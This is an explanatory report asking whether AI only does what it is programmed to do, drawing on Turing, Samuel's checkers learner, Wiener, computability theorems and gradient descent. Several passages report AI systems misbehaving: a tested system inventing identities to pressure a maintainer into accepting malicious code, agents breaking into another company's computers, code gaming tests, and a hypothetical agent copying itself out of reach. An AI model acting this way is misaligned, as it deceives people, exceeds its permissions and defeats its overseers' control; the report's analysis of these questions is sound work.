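# Is AI just programming under human control, and does its danger depend on human-like concept formation?

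## The two arguments and the terms they use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines to do work that people normally need intelligence to do, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing software. The dispute over what such machines could do, and whether they could turn on their makers, began before the machines existed. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas about a planned mechanical computer. Two arguments recur in this dispute. The first, the programming argument, is that AI only does what people program it to do, so people remain in control of it. The second, the replication argument, is that AI is dangerous if and only if a mechanism can reproduce the way human beings form concepts. Writers often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

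Current versions of the first argument, that AI is just programming under human control, are easy to find. The Federalist's *AI Won't Destroy Your Life* says AI is "merely executing programmed responses" and concludes that it will always be, in a phrase from a book by Paul O'Hara and Steven Umbrello, a "dumb machine that can be controlled by us". In August 2026 the neuroscientist Anil Seth told the BBC much the same about Anthropic's AI systems that had acted outside their intended limits, saying they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed (2026), in *Going rogue*, sets Seth's remark beside the opposite worry from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new systems. One system under test had invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said it had never before seen "risks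 around autonomy and deception manifest this clearly, without specific prompting".

Both remarks could be true, because a machine might follow its instructions and still do something nobody asked for, depending on what counts as an instruction.

### Terms

A *program* is a finite set of instructions that a computer executes. The computer scientist Aalok Thakkar compares traditional software to a recipe, where following the steps gives a predictable result. For example, in software that calculates parking fees, a programmer has written down the hourly rate and the arithmetic, so anyone who reads the code can say what a three-hour stay will cost.

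A *trained model* is a system whose behaviour depends on numbers, called *parameters* or weights, that nobody wrote by hand. An optimisation procedure, which is itself a program, sets them by running through data. In *No Ghost in the Machine*, Halpern describes this process for software that identifies cats. Programmers start with neutral numbers and run the software on thousands of pictures. The procedure raises the numbers that helped to tell cats from other things, lowers those that did not, and repeats the process. At the end, the programmers may not know which feature of a picture the software uses to identify cats. It could be a single pixel in one corner that happened to be lit in every cat photograph.

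The *objective* is the quantity that people set a training process or a running system to raise or lower, such as prediction error or a test score. In *New rules for living with intelligent machines*, Thakkar gives the example of a system whose objective is to keep users engaged, which may put sensational material first because it engages them.

A *large language model*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a model trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It usually has billions of parameters. An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually through software tools such as a web browser, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. *General intelligence* is the ability to learn and act well across the range of tasks that people can handle. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. In machines, general intelligence is often called AGI.

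In this report, *concept formation* means grouping particular things under a general idea that one can apply to new cases and combine with other ideas. For example, a child who has met three dogs can recognise a fourth and understand what a guard dog must be. *Human control* means people's ability to set a system's aims, foresee and observe what it does, and stop or correct it in time.

### The programming argument

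An essay from the Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, makes the case at length. It answers the physicist Max Tegmark, who asks what will happen once machines outsmart people at every task. The essay's reply is that people decide which tasks AI performs. Machines have no values, so someone must tell them what to value and how much; they depend on people for energy, materials and code; and they have an off switch. Laid out in steps, with the premises that usually go unspoken marked as such, the argument runs:

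1. An AI system is a computer running a program.
2. A computer running a program does only what the program's instructions lay down.
3. People write the instructions and set the objectives.
4. *(Hidden)* If a machine only follows instructions that people wrote, people can foresee what it will do.
5. *(Hidden)* If people can foresee what a machine will do, they can control it.
6. Therefore people remain in control of AI.

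Steps 1 to 3 concern where a machine's behaviour comes from. The conclusion requires that someone know the behaviour in advance and be able to interrupt it, but these steps address neither requirement.

Halpern, a programmer who joined IBM in 1957, firmly accepts the first three steps. He holds that a computer merely executes a program and that no robot will ever decide to kill. But he contradicts step 4 when he writes that a designer who puts enough layers of processing between what a robot detects and what it does may find it impossible to foresee how the robot will handle a given situation. His discussion of missile defence also counts against step 5. Events there move too fast for any user to correct something the designer overlooked, so an officer might see the mistake coming and have no time to act. Even when people have time, they may not use it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for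 humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road, and attributes such behaviour to a habit of trusting machines even after a warning.

The Internet Governance Project acknowledges in its essay that an autonomous weapon can get out of control and kill people, and compares this to a runaway train. But it insists that those who programmed and deployed the weapon remain responsible. "Control" has two meanings here. It can mean that people are answerable for what happens, which steps 1 to 3 largely support, or that they can stop the system. Anyone reassured by the argument is relying on the second meaning, which requires steps 4 and 5 to be true.

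### The replication argument

The second argument is a natural one for followers of Ayn Rand (1905–1982), the Russian-born American novelist whose philosophy, Objectivism, treats forming concepts as the distinctive power of the human mind. In a forum post titled *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Different From Ayn Rand's Immortal Robot?*, a reader asks whether the fear of AI harming people beyond their control depends on the assumption that AI would be alive and conscious and would have, as humans do, "the capacity for volitional conceptual thought". The reader also asks whether the fear is warranted if it does depend on that assumption.

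Because the replication argument claims "if and only if", it has two halves. The "only if" half is the one that reassures people:

1. AI is dangerous only if it can escape human control.
2. *(Hidden)* Only something that thinks as people do can escape human control.
3. Nothing thinks as people do unless it forms concepts as people do.
4. Therefore AI is dangerous only if a mechanism can reproduce human concept formation.

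The "if" half supports the alarm:

1. A machine that formed concepts as people do could understand whatever people understand, including the means by which they control it.
2. *(Hidden)* Someone would build such a machine, and it would have aims that clash with people's and the means to pursue them.
3. Therefore, if a mechanism can reproduce human concept formation, AI is dangerous.

People who link AI's danger to human-like intelligence can still disagree about whether to fear it, because they may disagree about whether engineers can replicate that intelligence. Chris Gousmett, a retired information manager, thinks they can't. In the Otago Daily Times' *Is it possible that AI could outsmart humans?* he argues that to design a system as intelligent as ourselves, we would have to be more intelligent than we are, which is a contradiction. He adds the programming argument, that AI is just a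 computer program with no self that could form an intention, and concludes that nobody need fear AI enslaving humanity. A reader who accepted his link between human-like intelligence and danger, but expected engineers to succeed, would have good reason to be afraid.

In an essay, the Internet Governance Project disputes the hidden premise in the "only if" half. It points out that viruses, cockroaches and rats compete with people very successfully without being super-intelligent. It argues that a real rival would have to be alive, meaning that it has physical autonomy, a survival instinct and the ability to replicate itself, and that machines are nowhere near having any of these. The essay shows that one can defend the programming argument and still reject the replication argument.

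The first premise is also open to doubt. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the risk to people grows with how much control a user cedes to an agent. If a user hands over control, the agent can do damage without having to escape control or think like a person. Gousmett allows that a programmer could design something destructive. He thinks this supports his argument, since the machine did not think of it, but the machine would still be dangerous.

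### Four possible cases

Whether a mechanism can reproduce human concept formation and whether people control AI are separate questions. Each can be answered yes or no, and examples of all four combinations are easy to imagine.

| | People are in control | People are not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **A mechanism can reproduce human concept formation** | A machine that forms concepts as a chemist does suggests experiments to a laboratory. It has no tools of its own, the staff check every suggestion, and they can switch it off. | A machine with the same ability runs as an agent on the open internet. It copies itself to computers whose owners do not notice, and nobody can find all the copies. |
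| **No mechanism can reproduce it** | A car park's camera reads number plates and records the time for the fee. It can do nothing else, and an attendant can overrule it. | A missile-defence system without a single concept fires seconds after a radar signal, too fast for an officer to catch a flaw in its design. |

The car park case is adapted from Gousmett and the missile defence case from Halpern; the upper two cases are imaginary. None of the four involves a contradiction, so proving that machines can or cannot form concepts would not settle whether people control the machines they have.

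The two are logically separate but might still go together in practice. A machine that can form new concepts may find a way round a safeguard that would always work on a number-plate reader. Learning that replication was possible would be some reason to worry more about control, though how much more would depend on what else the machine could do and what its makers had connected it to.

A defender of the programming argument might object that humans did make the decision in the lower right-hand case, because the designers had already settled when the missiles would fire. Halpern takes this view of who decides. But if a decision built into the design is enough for control, then no machine behavior could ever belong in the right-hand column, and people "remain in control" even of a system that is shooting down an airliner by mistake.

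### Who tends to hold which view

People who insist that AI only follows instructions do so for two different purposes. Some want to calm fears. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, roughly fits this group. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang says AI agents are tools, not humanlike beings*, reports his view that people should treat agents as tools. Others want to assign blame rather than reassure. Hiltzik (2026), in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, maintains that the systems said to have run wild were under their handlers' control throughout, and that the handlers are the ones to worry about. He quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who faults the people who failed to engineer safe tests. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped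 a cybersecurity test* that talk of autonomy or intent lets a company avoid responsibility for neglecting basic engineering.

Computer scientists are not united behind either argument. Halpern thinks the idea of a machine that decides is incoherent. Thakkar accepts that systems work as designed but worries about results that their designers did not anticipate. Metro Silicon Valley's *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity* quotes Vinton Cerf, one of the founders of the internet, who finds it unnerving that engineers are "building machines that we don't understand".

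Philosophers have mostly argued about replication, meaning whether a machine that handles symbols by rule could ever understand what they mean. Humanist writers, including those at The Federalist, often cite John Searle's view that it could not. Humanist and religious writers tend to hold that machines lack something essential to a person, such as self-awareness, moral responsibility or, in an old phrase that Aeon recalls, "a spark of the divine". Not all of them conclude that AI is safe. The Federalist still expects harm to jobs and relationships, and mentions that the pope has also issued warnings. In the University of the Arts Helsinki's *AI does not threaten the world, but humans do*, the university's Dominik Schlienger says the computer is to the brain what the hammer is to the hand, and attributes the dangers of AI to sloppy human thinking.

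Most followers of Rand regard the fear of rebellious machines as a philosophical mistake. One reason comes from Rand's thought experiment about an immortal robot, which can have no values because it cannot die and so has nothing at stake. The economist George Reisman argues in Capitalism Magazine (2023) that intelligence belongs to living organisms and that computers, having no senses or limbs, can interact with the world only through the people who control them. Tracinski (2024), in *The AI Doomsday Cult*, attributes this fear to a false theory of consciousness as a stream of images on an inner screen, under which a chatbot fed on text might be conscious. Tracinski thinks that consciousness requires direct contact with the world. But a contributor to The Harry Binswanger Letter, an Objectivist forum, hopes to use Rand's theory of knowledge to build better AI, through "something analogous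 to concept formation".

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced systems from doing serious harm, are generally the most worried. Some expect machines to acquire purposes of their own. According to a sceptical Mind Matters article, *Can an AI Really Develop a Mind of Its Own?* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that AIs will develop independent minds with goals and desires. But the worry does not depend on that. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, one commentator objected to the phrase "rogue AI" because the agents had no agenda of their own. Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, agrees that the model had not replaced its given objective with a new one, but still finds the "didn't go rogue" description "deeply misleading".

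## What it means that a machine only follows its program

When Anil Seth told the BBC that Anthropic's systems had done what people told them to do, he could have meant that the computers carried out their instructions (*execution*), that the programmers specified or at least expected what the computers would do (*foresight*), or that the programmers wanted whatever the computers were working towards (*shared aims*). The programming argument mostly offers evidence of execution.

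Every working computer executes its program. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing explained why by distinguishing two kinds of mistake. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave in a way its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false output from a machine that is working properly, such as one programmed to print "0 = 1" repeatedly. Unless it has a fault, a computer cannot depart from its program. But this holds whether the software lands an aeroplane or crashes it, so execution alone is no evidence that a machine is safe.

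A machine can also follow its program exactly without the programmer foreseeing the result. Turing describes a computer with a random element, which might be instructed to throw a die and store the result. The person who wrote that instruction doesn't know what number the machine will store. Ordinary mistakes can also lead to unforeseen results. Suppose the programmer of the parking software means to charge a higher rate for stays of three hours or more, but types "more than three hours". The computer executes the line as written and undercharges everyone who stays for exactly three hours.

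A program can fail to serve its programmer's aims even when she foresees what it will do. Suppose a newspaper's programmer wants readers to find what they value and, having no better measure, ranks articles by the number of clicks. She may know that gossip will rise to the top. The software follows her instructions and does what she expected, but she still doesn't get what she wanted.

### Lovelace's objection and Turing's two replies

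Lovelace was writing about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. In her 1843 note, as Turing quotes it, she says that the Engine "has no pretensions to originate anything" and that it "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". People tend to repeat the second remark as the claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do. Turing points out in a footnote that Lovelace did not write "only". Without that word, the remark does not limit what the Engine could do.

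Lovelace's remark about originating does set a limit, but Turing thought it applied to the machines of her day. He agreed with Hartree, a fellow scientist, that she had seen no evidence of a machine that could think for itself, but that this was not evidence that no machine could. He added that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital computer. So if any digital computer could ever originate something, a large and fast enough Engine could too.

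In his first reply, Turing restated the objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and answered that machines surprised him all the time. He would work out in a hurry what the machine ought to do, make a mistake, and forget his assumptions by the time the result came. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. But he thought their confidence rested on the fallacy that a person who has a fact in mind immediately has all its consequences in mind too. Someone who knows how to multiply and has two 100-digit numbers in front of her has everything that determines the product, but she doesn't yet know what it is. Similarly, a programmer can know every line of her program without knowing what the lines will do together. The programming argument depends on this fallacy at step 4, where it moves from having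 written the instructions to foreseeing the results.

Surprise is a weak reply to Lovelace, though, because surprising people is different from originating something. A throw of the dice can surprise a gambler, and a composer's new quartet can be original without surprising friends who know her style. In a 1951 BBC broadcast, Turing said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating it. By that test, the same move in a game might count as original in front of a novice but not in front of an expert. Lovelace's defenders can fairly ask for more, for example that an originator understand what people already accept and be trying to change it.

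However, this defence of Lovelace does not help the programming argument. Anyone who relies on that argument for safety needs to know what the machine will do, and they don't learn this by crediting the programmer.

Turing's second reply was that machines can learn. He suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it. Part of the education would use punishment signals, which would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and reward signals, which would make it more likely to. He noted that this doesn't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but by methods too unorthodox for him to count the experiment a success. The teacher of such a machine, he wrote, "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to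 some extent.

*Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) argues that learning machines are the key to understanding Turing's answer to Lovelace. They do give him a better answer than his point that machines surprise him. His surprise came from slips of arithmetic that a careful programmer could avoid, but even someone who trains a learning machine carefully may not know how it arrives at its answers.

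Turing also considered how a machine can learn if its rules completely determine how it will react, since learning seems to change the rules. He replied that the basic rules stay the same, and learning changes only rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which hold for a time. He compared the basic rules to the Constitution of the United States, which can remain in force while the laws made under it change. A person could therefore write all of a machine's basic rules without writing any of the temporary ones.

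### Samuel's checkers program

The best-known machine of this kind at the time played checkers. Arthur Samuel of IBM described it in July 1959 in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*. He had been developing the program for years, mostly in his spare time, and it ran on an IBM 704.

To choose a move, the program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, usually at least three moves deep and never more than 20. It scores the boards at the end of each line of play. It then picks the move that leads to the best score on the assumption that the opponent will always reply in the most damaging way. The score is a weighted sum:

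score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each *f* measures how the two sides compare on one feature of the board, such as freedom to move or control of the centre. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much that feature counts. The program also adds a term for having more pieces than the opponent, and learning never changes that term.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights affect the program's choice of move. Suppose the program scores boards on two features, freedom to move with a weight of 4 and control of the centre with a weight of 2. Board A has values of 3 and −1 for these features, so it scores 12 − 2 = 10. Board B has values of 1 and 4, so it scores 4 + 8 = 12, and the program chooses B. If practice then raises the first weight to 8, board A scores 24 − 2 = 22 and board B scores 8 + 8 = 16, so the program plays the move that leads to A, although nobody has edited its code.

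Samuel's program adjusted its weights by comparing the score it first gave a board with a score from its next turn, which used more information because it came from looking further ahead. If the later score was higher, the features that had raised the first score needed more weight, and those that had lowered it needed less. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections and set the weights from the records. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which 16 were in use at any time. When a feature had the weakest record too often, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and brought in the next one. For practice, a learning version played against a version whose weights stayed fixed during each game. When the learner did well, its opponent took over its weights. The learning routine took about 650 instructions.

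The program played the first seven games in a way Samuel called "extremely poor". By the end of 28 games it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player, and at least 20 different features had held the largest weight at some point. In a second series of tests, after 42 games, the largest weight was four times the next largest and belonged to a feature that combined freedom to move with control of the centre. Samuel had defined both features, but he had not decided that one should count four times as much as the other.

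Samuel says in his abstract that a computer can learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, but he does not report a match against himself. The evidence in the paper is mostly about other people, including some fairly good amateurs who found the program "tricky but beatable" partway through the first series. Years later, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel conceded that a much improved version still could not outplay checker masters. He claims only that the program overtook its author, but that is enough to raise the question of how a machine can outplay the person whose instructions it follows.

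The IBM 704 ran Samuel's program from beginning to end, but Samuel only partly foresaw how it would behave. Bad play by opponents often misled the early version, and newly introduced features gained large weights on too little evidence. Samuel had to study the results to find out why the learning was so erratic. During part of the second series of tests, the computer also executed a programming error of his that stopped the fixed version from taking over the learner's weights.

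Samuel had to work deliberately to make the program's aims match his own. As part of defining the task, he made the program treat having more pieces as good. If he had reversed the sign, he says, the program would have learned to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. He also noticed a flaw in his test of learning. The test favoured scores that agreed with later scores, so a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, which never changes, without learning anything about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the program to include the count of pieces in its scores.

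### Wiener and Samuel on what comes out of a machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article adapted from a lecture and published in *Science* in May 1960, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it". He observed that people often take this to mean that a machine must always remain open to human interference, which is essentially the programming argument. He argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and can therefore be both effective and dangerous. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they build, but possibly long after it had finished its task.

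Wiener's main evidence was checkers. He wrote that learning machines could show "a marked superiority" over their programmer after 10 to 20 playing hours. Samuel's own figure was 8 or 10 hours. Neither man explains the difference, but they may have counted different games. The 28 games of Samuel's first series averaged 68 moves each. At his usual limit of about 30 seconds a move, they would have taken nearly 16 hours, which falls within Wiener's range. The difference doesn't affect the dispute, because on either figure a machine overtook its programmer in less than a day of play.

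Samuel could say that everything in the program's play came from him. He had written the rules of the game, the list of features, the rule for adjusting weights and the instruction that pieces are worth having. The program could not invent features, because Samuel had found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Wiener granted that the machine's set of features might be rigid, but he could say that its tactics were unforeseen and that its detailed weights were original, since they came from play. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ over whether "what was put in" means the instructions or the behaviour that results from them.

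Wiener overreached when he concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. Samuel could no longer predict his checkers program's next move, and perhaps could no longer beat it, but he could still correct it by stopping it whenever he liked, returning it to an earlier state or changing its settings by hand. People can also control a machine without being able to predict it, though this is easier when the machine is a checkers program with access to nothing but a board.

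In a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener was a little more careful and wrote that Samuel's computer "learns, or at least appears to learn". He also asked, in religious terms, whether a creator can play a real game, one he might lose, against something he made. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, a creature of his own who seems to get all his power to act from God. An inventor who builds a game-playing machine is a creator on a small scale, and if he can lose to it, then making every part of a thing does not guarantee control over it.

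Samuel replied to Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer laid down.

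Samuel concedes a good deal in the second half of that answer, since he did not specify in advance that control of the centre should count for so much. On his account, the program's apparent intention to control the centre is subsidiary because his rules produced it from his instruction to win. That shows where the intention came from, but not that Samuel foresaw it or would have approved of it.

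Wiener's example of the danger fits Samuel's description. He thought learning machines might one day decide when to fire missiles. Engineers could not train them on real wars, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country actually wanted, Wiener warned, the machine might win on points while sacrificing every interest the country had, "even that of national survival". Each step of its policy would derive from the programmers' rules, and the machine would need no will. The programmers would have supplied its intentions, in Samuel's sense, but the result would be the opposite of what they wanted.

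Two decades later, Samuel had not changed his mind. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "almost paranoid" and largely unjustified, and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings". But Wiener blamed people too. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview about whether computers might get the upper hand, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness". Both men thought a disaster would be the fault of human beings, but only Samuel found this reassuring. Wiener had the stronger position, because a disaster does the same harm whoever is at fault.

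### Samuel's dilemma

Samuel also offered his opponents a choice. A machine will do nothing, he wrote, until somebody has told it how. Anyone who disagrees must either accept magic or regard human will as an illusion and hold that people's actions "are as mechanical as the machine's". Since nobody in the dispute was defending magic, the second option has to do the work. With the unspoken steps filled in, the reasoning is roughly this:

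1. A machine's apparent intentions follow by fixed rules from what its programmer put in.
2. *(Hidden)* An intention that follows by fixed rules from earlier causes outside a thing is not that thing's own.
3. People have intentions of their own.
4. Therefore people's intentions do not arise in that way, and people are not mechanisms.

Someone who thinks that people are mechanisms must give up one of the premises. If a person's intentions follow by natural law from her genes and upbringing, then by premise 2 they are not hers, which contradicts premise 3. Samuel assumed that his readers would avoid this contradiction by denying that people are mechanisms, but they could reject premise 2 instead. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a person's choices can have complete physical causes and still be her own. A compatibilist need not call human will an illusion, and she cannot conclude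 that a machine lacks purposes of its own just because somebody programmed it.

Samuel's version of the programming argument therefore depends on the claim that human minds are not mechanisms, which no fact about computers can establish. Turing had pressed the same comparison ten years earlier, asking who could be sure that his own original work was not just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". He also compared the mind to an onion, in which each operation we can explain mechanically is a skin to be stripped off. He asked whether we would ever reach the "real" mind this way, or only a last skin with nothing inside it. Turing admitted that this was no proof, and described such comparisons as "recitations tending to produce belief". Samuel offered no proof either, and the question was open when both men wrote.

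If Samuel was right that no mechanism could have human will, then no machine has a will, but programmers may still fail to foresee what their machines do, and the machines may still do things their programmers don't want. The missiles in Wiener's example could still fire. Samuel's dilemma is a fair challenge to anyone who says that a machine rebels. Wiener invited it by writing about a machine's "originality" and its "real tactical intentions", though his warning would be just as strong without those phrases.

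### Fixed rules and foreseeable behaviour

A better defence of the programming argument would rely on determinism, not on claims about the will. A system is deterministic if its present state and its inputs completely fix what it does next. Most computer programs are deterministic, or would be without a random element, so it can seem that someone with enough patience could always predict what they will do.

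Turing gives an example in which this is plainly true. A wheel clicks through three positions, one each second, unless somebody holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights in one of the positions. The three positions and two lever settings make six combinations, and a table lists what happens next in each. Anyone who has the table and knows how the lever will move can predict everything the wheel will do.

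A digital computer is a machine of the same type with a much longer table. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer had about 2 to the power 165,000 possible states, which is roughly a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros. Nobody could write out that table, so in practice people find out what such a machine will do by running it, or by running the same program on another machine. The second machine reveals the result in advance only if it receives the same inputs and finishes first. Many of those inputs, such as the weather, an opponent's move or a customer's next question, come from outside the program and don't exist yet.

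Watching a machine from outside may help even less. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. The program was short and involved no randomness, and Turing could have worked out any answer by following its steps, but an observer who had only the answers could not.

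Determinism and foreseeability are thus separate properties. A system is deterministic if its present state fixes its future, and foreseeable to a particular person if she can work out that future with the information and time she has. Turing's wheel is both deterministic and foreseeable. His Manchester program is also deterministic, but an observer who cannot see inside it cannot foresee what it will do.

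### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Turing proved in the 1930s that there is no general method for predicting what a given program will do without running it. This is true even for the simple question of whether a program will ever stop, which is called the *halting problem*.

Suppose somebody has written a program called H that solves the problem. Given any program and any input, H always finishes, and it correctly reports either "stops" or "runs forever". Then it is easy to write another program, D, that works as follows:

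1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D uses H to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
3. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops.

When D is given its own text as input, it loops forever if H reports that it stops, and it stops if H reports that it runs forever. H is wrong in both cases. Since H was supposed to be right about every program, H cannot exist. The proof makes no assumption about how H works, so better engineering would not help.

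*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, describes *Rice's theorem* as a generalisation of Turing's result about deciding whether programs stop. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, not how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

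The proof turns the new question into the old one. Take the property of printing the word FIRE, and suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print it. To find out whether some program P stops on some input, write a new program that first runs P on that input, hides anything P prints, and then prints FIRE. The new program prints FIRE if P stops, and otherwise never gets that far. So the checker's verdict on the new program would reveal whether P stops. Since nothing can reveal that for every P, the checker cannot exist. The same construction works for other properties if one replaces the last step with a program that has the property in question. (If a program that runs forever without printing anything already has the property, one applies the argument to its opposite.)

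These theorems show that someone who has the complete text of a program cannot always work out what it will do, which refutes one version of step 4 in the programming argument. They hold for fixed, deterministic programs that people wrote line by line and that do no learning. In 1950, Turing gave a similar example of a question no machine could always answer: will the machine described here ever answer "Yes" to any question?

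People worried about AI can overstate these results. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that such theorems "deny 100%-guarantees for security". That is true of any single method meant to certify every possible program, but guarantees about particular programs are still possible. For example, a program that takes a positive whole number, subtracts one repeatedly, and stops at zero will always stop, because each step brings the number closer to zero. Engineers can write software in a restricted style that makes such proofs possible, and can refuse to use anything they cannot verify. Neither theorem rules out a checking tool that sometimes returns "don't know". Brcic and Yampolskiy's table lists Rice's theorem as proven, but marks the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

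The theorems also assume a computer with unlimited storage, which no real computer has. Without new input or a random element, a machine with a finite number of states must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. Running it for one step more than its number of states would therefore show whether it ever stops. That takes four clicks for Turing's wheel, with the lever left alone, and about 10 to the power 50,000 steps for the Manchester computer. A machine making a billion billion steps every second since the beginning of the universe would have made fewer than 10 to the power 36 by now.

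The same is true of a large language model, which is a finite object. To produce each word or piece of a word, it performs a limited number of additions and multiplications and then stops, so the halting problem does not arise. To find out whether any prompt would lead it to produce, say, working instructions for a poison, engineers could in principle try every prompt up to some maximum length. That list is finite, so the question is decidable, but the list is far too long to go through. If the model recognises 50,000 words and pieces of words, there are about 10 to the power 4,700 prompts that are exactly 1,000 pieces long. Engineers can test a sample of the prompts, or they can look for a proof that covers very many of them at once, as the proof about counting down to zero covers every number. Whether they can find such a proof depends on how well they understand the numbers inside the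 model, which no programmer wrote.

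## What programmers write and what training produces

Arthur Samuel's checkers program used 16 weights at a time, each applied to a feature of the board that Samuel had defined. A large language model has billions of parameters, and no programmer decided what any of them should measure. People still write the code that trains the model and design its *architecture*, the arrangement of additions and multiplications that turns a text into a prediction. They also set the objective and choose the data. Training then determines the parameters' values.

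Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next word or piece of a word in a text. The model is trained much like the software that learned to identify cats, but on a far larger scale. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the training code slightly changes each of the billions of parameters after every prediction, and repeats this billions of times.

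### Gradient descent with one parameter

A method called *gradient descent* calculates these changes. It works the same way for one parameter as for a billion, so a tiny example can illustrate it.

Suppose a programmer writes a model that multiplies its input, x, by a single parameter, w:

y = wx

Her data consist of one example, in which x is 2 and the right answer is 6. She sets the objective of making the squared error as small as possible:

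error = (wx − 6)²

She starts with w = 0, so the model's answer is 0 and the error is 36. The code then calculates the slope of the error, meaning how fast the error rises as w rises:

slope = 2x(wx − 6)

With w = 0, the slope is 2 × 2 × (0 − 6) = −24. A negative slope means that raising w will lower the error. To decide how far to move, the code multiplies the slope by a small number called the *learning rate*, which the programmer has set to 0.1:

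new w = w − 0.1 × slope

The first step therefore takes w from 0 to 2.4, and the code repeats the calculation from there.

| Step | w | Answer for x = 2 | Error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 36 | −24 |
| 1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 1.44 | −4.8 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 0.0576 | −0.96 |
| 3 | 2.976 | 5.952 | 0.0023 | −0.192 |

Each step covers four fifths of the remaining distance, so w approaches 3. The model will then output about 30 when x is 10, although the data contained no such example and nobody typed a 3 into the code.

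Now suppose the programmer changes the right answer in her data from 6 to −6 and leaves the code unchanged. The first two steps take w to −2.4 and then −2.88, and it approaches −3. The model now outputs about −30 when x is 10. Someone who had read all the code but not the data could not tell which of the two models training would produce.

The result depends on the code as well as the data, and the programmer chose both. If she had set the learning rate to 0.3, w would have jumped to 7.2, then back to −2.88, then up to about 11.2, moving further from the correct value each time.

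A defender of the programming argument could fairly reply that people also supply the data. In this example, that is enough to predict the result, since anyone can divide 6 by 2. But developers train a language model on trillions of words, and reading just one trillion, at 250 words a minute without sleep, would take a person more than 7,000 years. The trained model is also harder to interpret. Anyone who sees that w is 3 knows that the model in this example multiplies by three, but a single parameter of a language model means very little without the billions of others.

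### Later training and written instructions

A pretrained model continues texts. Developers have to train it further, or *fine-tune* it, before it will reliably answer questions as an assistant. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), developers usually start by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then collect people's judgements of which responses are better and train the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. One common way to do this is *reinforcement learning*, in which the training code raises the probability of responses that earned a high score.

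Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing software that passes a set of tests. They supply a way to score the model's attempts rather than the right answer. Jose and Stastny point out in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) that such scores are imperfect, because code can sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem.

The company running a model usually adds written instructions, called a *system prompt*, which the model processes before the user's message. A system prompt changes only the model's input, although it resembles a program in that someone writes commands and the machine responds. The computer executes the model's arithmetic exactly, but whether the output follows the system prompt depends on the model's parameters. Parking software applies the hourly rate a programmer writes into it every time. If a programmer writes "never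 recommend a medicine" in a system prompt, the model will probably comply, because its training rewarded following instructions, but nothing in its architecture forces it to.

### "Grown, not crafted"

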